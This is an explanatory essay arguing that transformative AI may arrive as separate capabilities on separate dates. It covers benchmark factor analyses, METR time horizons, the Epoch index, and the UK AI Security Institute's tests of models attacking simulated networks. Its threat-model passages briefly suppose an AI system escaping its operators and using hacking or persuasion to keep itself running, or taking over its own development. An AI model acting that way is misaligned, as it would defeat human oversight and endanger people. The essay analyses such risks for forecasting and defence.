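# Transformative AI as separate capabilities with separate dates and risks

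## The claim that transformative AI is not one event

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of it usually give one date, or one probability curve over dates. Some researchers object that one date is not enough, because AI may gain different abilities in different years, and each ability brings its own dangers. These abilities include breaking into computer systems, helping people make biological weapons, persuading people, carrying out AI research and doing physical work.

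The trouble appears as soon as two people compare forecasts. Suppose both say "AI by 2030". One means that some company will have, in its own data centre, a system that matches a skilled professional at most desk work. The other means that machines will by then be doing most of the world's desk work. These are different events, and decades could separate them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, imagine a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the researchers directed and checked it.)

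The choice of event can affect a forecast more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues count this 69-year gap among the effects of question framing, so it should not be read entirely as a considered view about two stages of progress. It still shows that a predicted date for AI conveys little unless the forecast specifies which AI it means.

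### What the terms mean

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" its usual definition in 2016. It means future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this definition is based on effects, a forecaster can discuss very large consequences without first settling whether a machine thinks as a person does.

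Defining a technology by its effects can make it hard to say which systems qualify. Suppose this year's models could remake the economy within twenty years even if all research stopped, and next year's could do it in two. The later models would bring about the change, so it is unclear whether the earlier ones, which could also have done it, were transformative AI. Whether a system qualifies also depends on investment, law and politics, not just on what it can do.

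In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to improve the term by splitting it into levels. They start from "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons also qualify. The levels depend on how broad and how extreme the change is.

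| Level | What changes for good | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

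Karnofsky's comparison belongs in the bottom row, and most forecasting work uses "transformative AI" in his sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their day might already reach the top row if states used it widely for surveillance or autonomous weapons. They also thought that the bottom row might not require human-level intelligence, because many separate AI services could together do most economically relevant work. They found no clear evidence that any single technology had produced change on that scale alone, though clusters of technologies had. If transformation comes from a cluster, the technologies in it need not all arrive in the same year.

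That is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it isn't evidence about dates. The paper does not claim that AI must pass through the levels in order, and it leaves open whether smaller transformations would come first and serve as warnings. Nuclear weapons changed war but did not, at least directly, lead to a broader transformation.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ widely. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related terms, including transformative AI. One requires human-level performance on most economically valuable work. A stricter one requires matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Others require a system that sets and pursues complex goals by itself, or one that automates nearly all AI research. A system could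 meet some of these definitions but not others.

A capability threshold is a stated level of one ability at which people expect a particular benefit or danger to begin. "Good at biology" is too vague to be a threshold, but "enables someone without laboratory training to finish a named procedure that they could not finish with a search engine" comes close, because it specifies the task, the user and the comparison, so somebody could test it.

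Even a clear threshold has more than one date. The arrival date is when someone first shows that an AI system has crossed it. Wide availability comes later, or never, if the developer keeps the system to itself. Actual harm is a further event. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. They cite American manufacturing, where the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after its first adoption. They also warn against relying on that precedent, because software spreads faster than motors. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

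A thief who steals a model, or an employee who misuses one, can do harm before the public has access to it. A system may also have an ability for months before anybody thinks to test for it, so the recorded arrival date is the date when someone discovered the ability.

### Three claims that come apart

The argument against the single date is really three claims.

- The arrival dates differ: AI crosses the thresholds for different abilities at times far enough apart to matter.
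- The risks differ: the abilities lead to different harms, by different routes, and call for different defences.
- The risks are independent: learning whether one harm happens does not change the probability of another.

They are easy to run together, and any of them could be true with the other two false.

Capabilities can arrive on different dates and still pose the same danger. For example, hacking ability might arrive in 2027 and persuasive ability in 2031, but both might matter only because an AI system that had escaped its operators could use either to keep itself running. In that case, there would be one danger and one defence, which is to prevent the escape. The risks would not be independent either, since the same escape would set off both.

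If a company releases one model that crosses the thresholds for both hacking and biology, the two capabilities arrive on the same date, but their risks still differ. An attack on hospital computers and an epidemic are different harms, and software patches don't protect against an epidemic. However, if the same safeguards block both uses, the risks are not independent, because someone who gets around the safeguards for one purpose can probably do so for the other.

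Outcomes can also be independent when the date and the kind of risk are the same, though the example is more artificial. Two water companies on different continents run unrelated software, and a new model exposes both on the same day to the same sort of attack. Different criminals, unaware of each other, attack the two companies. An observer who already knows the date and the model's abilities learns nothing about one company's outcome from hearing that the attack on the other succeeded.

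Independence is the easiest claim to assume without noticing. If two harms each have a 10% chance, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together. Different dates do not settle which figure is closer to the truth, because abilities that depend on the same chips, money and training methods could arrive years apart and still speed up or slow down together.

### Ways of dividing the date

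The most direct way to divide the date of transformative AI is by field of work. In each field, people at first outperform machines. Then people working with machines outperform either alone, which some writers call a cyborg period. Finally, machines do as well without people. Chess has gone through all three stages. For a time after programs became formidable players, a person with a program could still beat the program alone. Some fields may never reach the last stage, and some may pass through the middle one too quickly for anyone to notice.

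On this view, each field has two thresholds that matter for different dangers. AI can help a criminal once it reaches the earlier threshold, where a person with AI outperforms a person without it. To cause harm without a human accomplice, an AI system would have to reach something closer to the later threshold. Even a question about a single field, such as "when will AI be dangerous in cybersecurity?", therefore has two answers.

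The order in which AI crosses these thresholds could matter as much as the dates. If AI speeds up research on making AI safe before it speeds up research on making AI powerful, people will be better prepared for the powerful systems. If AI helps governments bargain with each other before it helps them fight, they might agree on limits they couldn't otherwise reach. The reverse could happen in either case. Specialists tend to see the threshold in their own field as the decisive one. An AI researcher can easily picture how automating AI research would change everything else, but mass persuasion could also change AI research by changing what voters will tolerate. The case for separate transitions allows for such influences between fields.

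*Four Phases of AGI* instead divides transformative AI by level of general ability. Below-human systems, such as the chatbots of the time, produce biased or false output, enable fraud and give some help with weapons. Human-level systems add the loss of jobs, the concentration of power and the possibility that AI takes over its own development. Moderately superhuman systems add a serious risk that people lose control, though people would still have a realistic chance of winning a conflict with them. Superintelligent systems are defined as those that would win such a conflict. The essay offers one possible schedule, which assumes that investment and development continue at current rates: human-level systems from 2025 to 2028, moderately superhuman systems until 2035, and superintelligence after that.

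This is only partial support for the whole argument. The essay replaces one date with several and gives each its own dangers, but it keeps a single scale of general ability, on which all abilities rise more or less together. It grants that abilities may advance at different rates, so a system in one phase can have some skills that belong to another. Four dates in a fixed order are enough if those exceptions are small, but if they are large, the phases no longer describe any actual system. The essay explains well why people talk past each other. Those who expect progress to end below human level worry about bias, those who expect it to level off near human level worry about jobs, and those who expect no stop worry about losing control altogether.

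A third way to divide transformative AI is by danger. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a short article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, argues that an AI needs skill in only one dangerous area, not general intelligence, to enable biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a novice's radioactive "dirty bomb". The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one such area and mediocre everywhere else.

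The first half of this claim is hard to dispute, but the prediction goes further than the argument needs. A narrow skill has to be high to be dangerous, but the system's other skills do not have to be low, so a broadly capable system could cross the same threshold. Transformer also treats loss of control as an exception that does depend on AGI, without giving a reason. A system with exceptional hacking skill and few other abilities might cause its operators a good deal of trouble, so the distinction seems less clear than the article suggests.

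The same article borrows a phrase from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who has proposed thinking about "timelines till things get crazy". The phrase shifts attention from what a system is to what happens to people. But it again produces a single date, presumably the earliest of several, and a health ministry could not tell from that date alone whether the disruption would fall within its responsibilities.

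*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, posted in August 2026, lists fourteen errors that Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says he often sees in forecasts. One is "assuming capabilities arrive together". The entry just before it is using the same words to forecast very different things. Careful definitions fix the confusion over words, but two forecasters with identical definitions could still be wrong about whether capabilities arrive together, and only evidence about AI systems can correct them.

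### The case for keeping one date

Some AI researchers take the argument further and say that AGI is not a coherent thing to predict. As Sarma and colleagues report the objection, AI abilities emerge unevenly, so a system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. On this view, if the unevenness persists, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the parts.

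Their reply is that unevenness does not make every definition collapse. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition stays perfectly clear however ragged the path. The last tasks simply haven't fallen yet. In symbols, let T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ be the dates on which AI reaches expert level at each of n tasks. Then

T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

and so long as AI masters every task eventually, a maximum exists, whether the dates fall within a month or across a century.

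The claim that transformative AI is not one event is correct, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A network defender needs to know when AI will be able to hack, while someone worried about the first serious danger of any kind needs the earliest date among all the dangerous tasks. If, for example, AI reached expert level at hacking in 2027, at laboratory biology in 2029 and at running a large company in 2045, a forecast of "AGI in 2045" would be exactly right, but a network defender who relied on it would be eighteen years late. Danger could come even sooner, since a system may give a novice useful help well before it reaches expert level itself.

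Another problem with the reply is that it defends a definition that covers "all tasks", while the review's own working definition of AGI covers "most economically valuable work". The second definition is harder to defend, because someone has to decide how to count and weight the tasks. Sarma and colleagues nearly admit this when they observe that a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains might be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left. They end by recommending that forecasters say exactly what they are predicting and track several dimensions of ability, which puts them close to the people who reject a single date.

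A better defence of using a single date is that one ability might quickly lead to the others. The earliest and latest dates would then be close together, and giving only one would lose little information. The usual candidate is the automation of AI research, since a system that improved AI fast enough might reach the remaining thresholds within months. The definitions do not rule this out, so determining whether the dates are close together or far apart requires evidence.

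The large AI companies already plan for several thresholds rather than one. Each has a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which safeguards the developer would add at which levels of dangerous ability. Sarma and colleagues name OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and note that all of them tie safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities and not to the arrival of general intelligence. Anthropic, for instance, has treated the ability to do AI research autonomously as a separate threshold. The frameworks show that developers think the risks differ enough to need separate tests, but they are not evidence that the capabilities will arrive on different dates, because one new model could cross several thresholds at once.

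### Five questions for each ability

To test the argument on a particular ability, one has to keep apart several facts that a single date merges.

- What did people forecast? The wording matters, since a forecast that AI will "transform cybersecurity" can never be wrong, while one that names a task and a year can.
- When did someone first show the ability? A test by outsiders counts for more than a developer's announcement, and success against a real target for more than a good score on an examination.
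- When did it become widely available? A company can offer the public a version that refuses dangerous requests while a few trusted customers use the full one. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, that kind of control is largely gone.
- What else does harm require? A weapon needs materials and skilled hands, and a fraud needs a victim with money. Where these are scarce, harm may trail the ability by years or never follow.
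- What defence exists, and how fast does it work? A company can sometimes repair its software in a day, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to test and distribute. The ability may also help the defenders, as when a model that finds flaws in software finds them first for the people who maintain it.

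## Whether AI capabilities rise together

If AI systems improved at everything at the same pace, a single date for transformative AI would leave out little. Some researchers check this by comparing many models at once to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on the others. Their results mostly suggest that abilities go together. Other researchers track separate abilities over time and find large gaps in how fast they improve, which can be true even if the first result is right.

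### What a general factor is

Factor analysis comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, even when the tests had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold.

To look for it in AI, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. One test may give marks out of 100 and another a rating in the thousands, so the researcher rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test rise in a straight line with scores on the other, 0 means no such relation, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.

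A general factor is a single hidden quantity that could produce all of these correlations. Let gᵢ be the amount of it that model i has. The model's rescaled score on test j is then

zᵢⱼ = λⱼ gᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly test j depends on the factor, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. If the peculiar parts have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between tests j and k is λⱼ × λₖ. Two tests with loadings of 0.85 should therefore correlate at about 0.72. The researcher looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations, and adds another factor only if one leaves too much unexplained.

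Studies usually report the share of variation in scores that the leading factor accounts for. This share can sound more impressive than it is, because it largely restates the average correlation between tests. For example, if 12 tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, the leading factor accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12 of the variation, or about 75%.

Factor analysis also can't establish what the factor is. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A researcher with only those two measurements would find a general factor but couldn't tell from the data that it was age. For language models, the obvious counterparts of age are release date and model size, which researchers measure by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

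### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that the average correlation between the tests was 0.73 and that the study's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Correlations alone cannot show whether the result points to "artificial general intelligence or achievement", in the words of the study's subtitle, because a model could score well across the tests either through general ability or by having learned the material.

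Other samples of models and tests give different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found only positive correlations among six major benchmarks, but the correlation between a test of writing short programs and a test of hard general knowledge was just 0.04. Some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models, so the 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

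Zhu tested more carefully whether there is one factor or several, using scores that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, at 0.79 on average. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the real table with tables of random numbers of the same shape, and only one factor was stronger than those from the random tables. When Zhu fitted three factors instead, the leading one still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

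Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools, but these four did not form a separate factor. Zhu hid the scores on each of them in turn and predicted those scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a single average. This small gain reversed under another family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data worse. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them.

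Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Zhu also removed the part of each score that release date could predict. The leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no fall. A forecaster should not discard the part that release date predicts, because it includes the progress being forecast.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, Kearns (2025) examines how capabilities rise together with model size rather than over time. The data are scores for 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, ranging from spotting sarcasm to following shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it dropped to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for each model's number of parameters. A standard factor analysis produced one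 factor with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that this factor mostly stands in for size. An alternative analysis, which includes size explicitly and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, produced three substantial factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%.

As models grow, they first get better at counting objects and reading simple formulas. They get better at recognising sarcasm and making common-sense judgements about causes later, and tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation over several steps improve mainly in the largest models. This is close to the evidence required for the argument for separate dates, because the abilities appear one after another as a single cause, model size, increases.

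The case against the general factor has a weak point, though, because the number of factors depends heavily on what a researcher assumes about the shape of progress. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, almost the same three factors appeared, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve broke up the general factor rather than the allowance for size.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard, with over 4,000 models and six benchmarks, to compare six possible structures for the data. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for the question's benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, while several of the separate factors hardly changed. Skill at following instructions, for example, depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model after its initial training. Some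 of the tuning associated with better instruction-following was also associated with worse results on a test of less formal reasoning. Tuning can apparently move an ability away from the general trend, even when developers were working on a different ability.

Kearns calls the general factor illusory, while Hardy and colleagues call it real and stable. Both find that the factor correlates with model size, so they disagree less about the findings than about whether such a factor should count as an ability.

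Other disagreements come from the choice of models and methods. A leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones will show high correlations between benchmarks because larger models tend to do better on all of them, just as older pupils would on tests given to a whole school. Rules for counting factors also differ. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors under a more generous rule. The big samples contain less information than their size suggests, because many entries on the public leaderboard are variants of a few base models.

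All of these studies leave out much of what matters for transformative AI. Nearly all their benchmarks test what a model can do by typing, and none requires it to move a robot, carry out a laboratory procedure or change a real person's mind. A strong general factor among written tests is only weak evidence that those abilities improve along with the ones tested.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

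Benchmarks also wear out, which makes it hard to follow progress over time. A test that no model can do shows no improvement, and neither does one that every model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

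score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ (Cₘ − Dᵦ)).

Here Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ is how sharply scores change around that difficulty. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If αᵦ is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88%, and one a unit less capable scores 12%.

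A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known results. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test. An old model that took an easy test can be compared with a new model that took a hard one if a middling model took both. On the paper's scale, which has arbitrary units, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 a year. The index applies the same method to newer data and rescales the results, so its points are in different units.

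To give the scale some meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon, a measure that the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, by how long those tasks take a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

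The capability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. By the paper's formula, a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months.

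Ho and colleagues built the scale without information about task length, so this is decent evidence that it measures something real. But the tasks behind these horizons mostly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the scale may not predict success at nursing or negotiation.

The index also cannot show that capability is one thing, because its method assumes this by fitting a single number to each model, however many abilities lie underneath. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this. Evidence of several abilities would appear in the errors, where models score above or below what the index predicts. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted at fixing real software, and several of them do worse than predicted on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on that test. In a related analysis of much the same data, Greg Burnham at Epoch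 AI found a second dimension, strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

Such differences between companies affect arrival dates. AI crosses a threshold for hacking as soon as any one model does, and that model need not be the best overall. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, because it omits any ability that no benchmark covers and counts an ability many times if many benchmarks cover it.

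### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison between abilities because they measure them all in human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compared existing benchmarks for software tasks (METR's own), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), contest mathematics (MATH and mock papers for the American AIME exam), science questions (GPQA Diamond), and operating a computer through its screen or a web browser (OSWorld and WebArena). The study also used data on Tesla's self-driving software and on questions about videos.

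For most benchmarks, METR estimated how long people need for each task and fitted a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR assumed their curves were as steep as the one for its own software tasks. For self-driving, it used a different method based on the time between failures.

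| Field | 50% time horizon in the 2025 study | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

AI's ability to operate a computer was improving about as fast as its ability in mathematics and code but from a much lower level, and METR put it about two years behind. The gap was fifty-fold, which is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at one doubling every four months. If both trends continued, the lag would stay at two years. With self-driving the gap grows, because self-driving ability takes 20 months to double, and an ability that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time.

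Poor tools may partly explain why AI lags at operating a computer. OSWorld reports that 75% of failed examples came from inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR points out that this might not explain the lag on WebArena, where a system can read the structure of a web page as text.

Length was a poor guide to difficulty for videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gradual decline gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is mostly evidence that the measure does not suit the task.

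These levels are now more than a year old, and the best systems have since become too capable for the software tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The page also repeats the 2025 study's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If so, a system that can do days of work in one field may manage only minutes in another.

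That range is an expectation that nobody has measured. The 2025 benchmarks left out most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also thought it plausible that people build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. If so, there is the least data on the abilities that improve most slowly.

A statistical critique by Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), makes the comparison between fields harder still. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that average difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that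 take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The critique doesn't affect the finding that horizons grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian found that their direct estimates of each system's ability, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The critique weakens the case for treating a ratio between two horizons as a distance between two abilities. When one field's horizon is a fiftieth of another's, the gap in ability could be large or modest. The flat stretch also comes from software tasks, and other fields may have flat stretches elsewhere or none.

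Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such work, forecasters would do better to estimate when AI will reach a given success rate on specific tasks than to extrapolate a time horizon.

### Why some abilities run ahead

AI is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and the leading explanation for it is how developers train models.

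A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it some skill at almost anything that people write about. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score is called a verifiable reward when a computer can check whether the answer is right. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run code to see whether it passes tests. These checks take little time or money, so a developer can run an enormous number of them.

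Other abilities can't be checked this way. It may take a year to find out whether a business decision was good, and luck affects the result. A developer needs people to hear an argument to learn whether it changes anybody's mind. A laboratory procedure can take days and use up materials, and a robot can break. The developer therefore gets fewer scores, and they arrive later and are noisier, so the same effort produces less improvement. Companies also have an incentive to work on whatever brings returns soonest, which would widen the gap between these abilities and those that are easier to check.

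Some evidence fits this account. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. But scoring the whole work may simply set a higher standard, in which case scores would fall however the agents had been trained.

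The timing of progress only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely with verifiable rewards. Ho and colleagues found that growth on their capability scale nearly doubled in speed in 2024, the year reasoning models appeared, but they estimate that the change came several months before the first of these models.

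If an ability could be scored quickly and automatically but still lagged far behind, that would count against the explanation. Computer use is close to such a case. A program can often check whether a file has ended up in the right folder, yet in 2025 computer-use skills lagged far behind mathematics and code. Developers may not have trained much for them by then, but that claim needs evidence about what developers did. Otherwise, it could be used to explain away any contrary result.

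Verifiable rewards, meaning automatic scoring of a model's answers during training, would be a weaker explanation for uneven progress if an ability that programs cannot score improved as fast as mathematics. This could happen if skills carry over. For example, a model that learns to check its steps in a proof might also check its steps in a legal argument. An experiment could test this by training one of two copies of a model further on automatically scored mathematics and code, then comparing both copies on work that no program can score. If the trained copy improved as much on that work as on mathematics, verifiable rewards would not explain the uneven progress.

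Even if the explanation is right about the past, the lag might not continue. Developers could train a second model to grade essays, or replace a slow experiment with a simulation. How long the slower abilities stay behind would then depend on how well these substitutes work.

### One scale, several dates

Abilities can correlate strongly and still arrive years apart, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose five models score 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88% on a history test, and 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% on a hacking test. The correlation is exactly 1, so a factor analysis would show a perfect general factor. But every model scores at least 80% in history, and none scores above 25% in hacking. The dates depend on the difference between the two averages, which the analysis removes at the start by rescaling each test's scores to the same average.

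Even if AI ability were a single number, as the strongest believers in a general factor claim, a forecaster could still need separate dates for separate dangerous abilities. If that number rose by 15 points a year and two dangerous abilities had thresholds 30 points apart, AI would cross the second threshold two years after the first.

The two-year gap does not make the dates independent, either. Put the lower threshold 15 points above today's best system and the higher one 45 points above it, and let r be the growth in points per year. The waiting times are

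T₁ = 15 / r and T₂ = 45 / r,

so that T₂ is always three times T₁.

| Growth per year | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 points | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 15 points | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| 30 points | 6 months | 18 months | 1 year |

Someone who does not know the growth rate r is unsure when AI will cross either threshold. But if growth is steady, they can calculate exactly when AI will cross the higher threshold once it has crossed the lower one, so the two dates are fully dependent even though they never coincide.

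Real abilities are less tidy. Nobody knows how many points on an index correspond to useful help with a weapon, for instance, and a mistake about that threshold need not go with a mistake about hacking. Abilities also have the separate components that Hardy and colleagues found. A simple way to include them is to let the level of ability k at time t be

Aₖ(t) = G(t) + Sₖ(t),

where G is the general part and Sₖ is the part specific to that ability. AI crosses the threshold when Aₖ reaches it. The shared G ties the dates together, while differences in the thresholds and in Sₖ pull them apart. A weak correlation between two abilities would not settle the timing either, since unrelated abilities can reach their thresholds in the same month by chance.

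How a forecaster should react to a surprise therefore depends on its cause. Suppose a new model is much better at hacking than anyone expected. If the cause is a larger model or better general training, G has risen, and the forecaster should also bring forward the dates for other capabilities. If the developer trained the model specifically to hack, most of the change is in Sₖ, and those dates should hardly move.

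## Cyberattack capability

Hacking is the clearest case so far of a dangerous ability that AI gained early. In 2026, while researchers still disagreed about whether any system counted as AGI, AI systems began to complete attacks on simulated company networks without human help, and criminals used AI to break into real networks. Hacking ability is also easier to date than most abilities, because a government institute tested it throughout the year and OpenAI announced when it thought its models had crossed a threshold.

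### How testers measure hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, uses two kinds of test. The simpler kind gives a model one small target with a weakness to find. AISI assigns each task the time an expert would need, then uses the model's results to calculate a time horizon, as METR does for software. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It requires an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%, and allows a model only 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per task. Under those rules, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

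In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above the faster trend.

AISI could not tell how wide the gap was because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. These tasks therefore can't be used to calculate a reliable doubling time for the period after February 2026.

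The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The attacker starts by surveying a company's network and finishes by stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

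When an attack has many steps, a small improvement in the success rate at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish all 32 about 30% of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish about 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, but this effect helps explain how a model can go from never finishing an attack to finishing it regularly within a few months.

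| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

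Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Its failed runs also went far, and it averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could be due to chance. Cooling Tower simulates a site with industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before.

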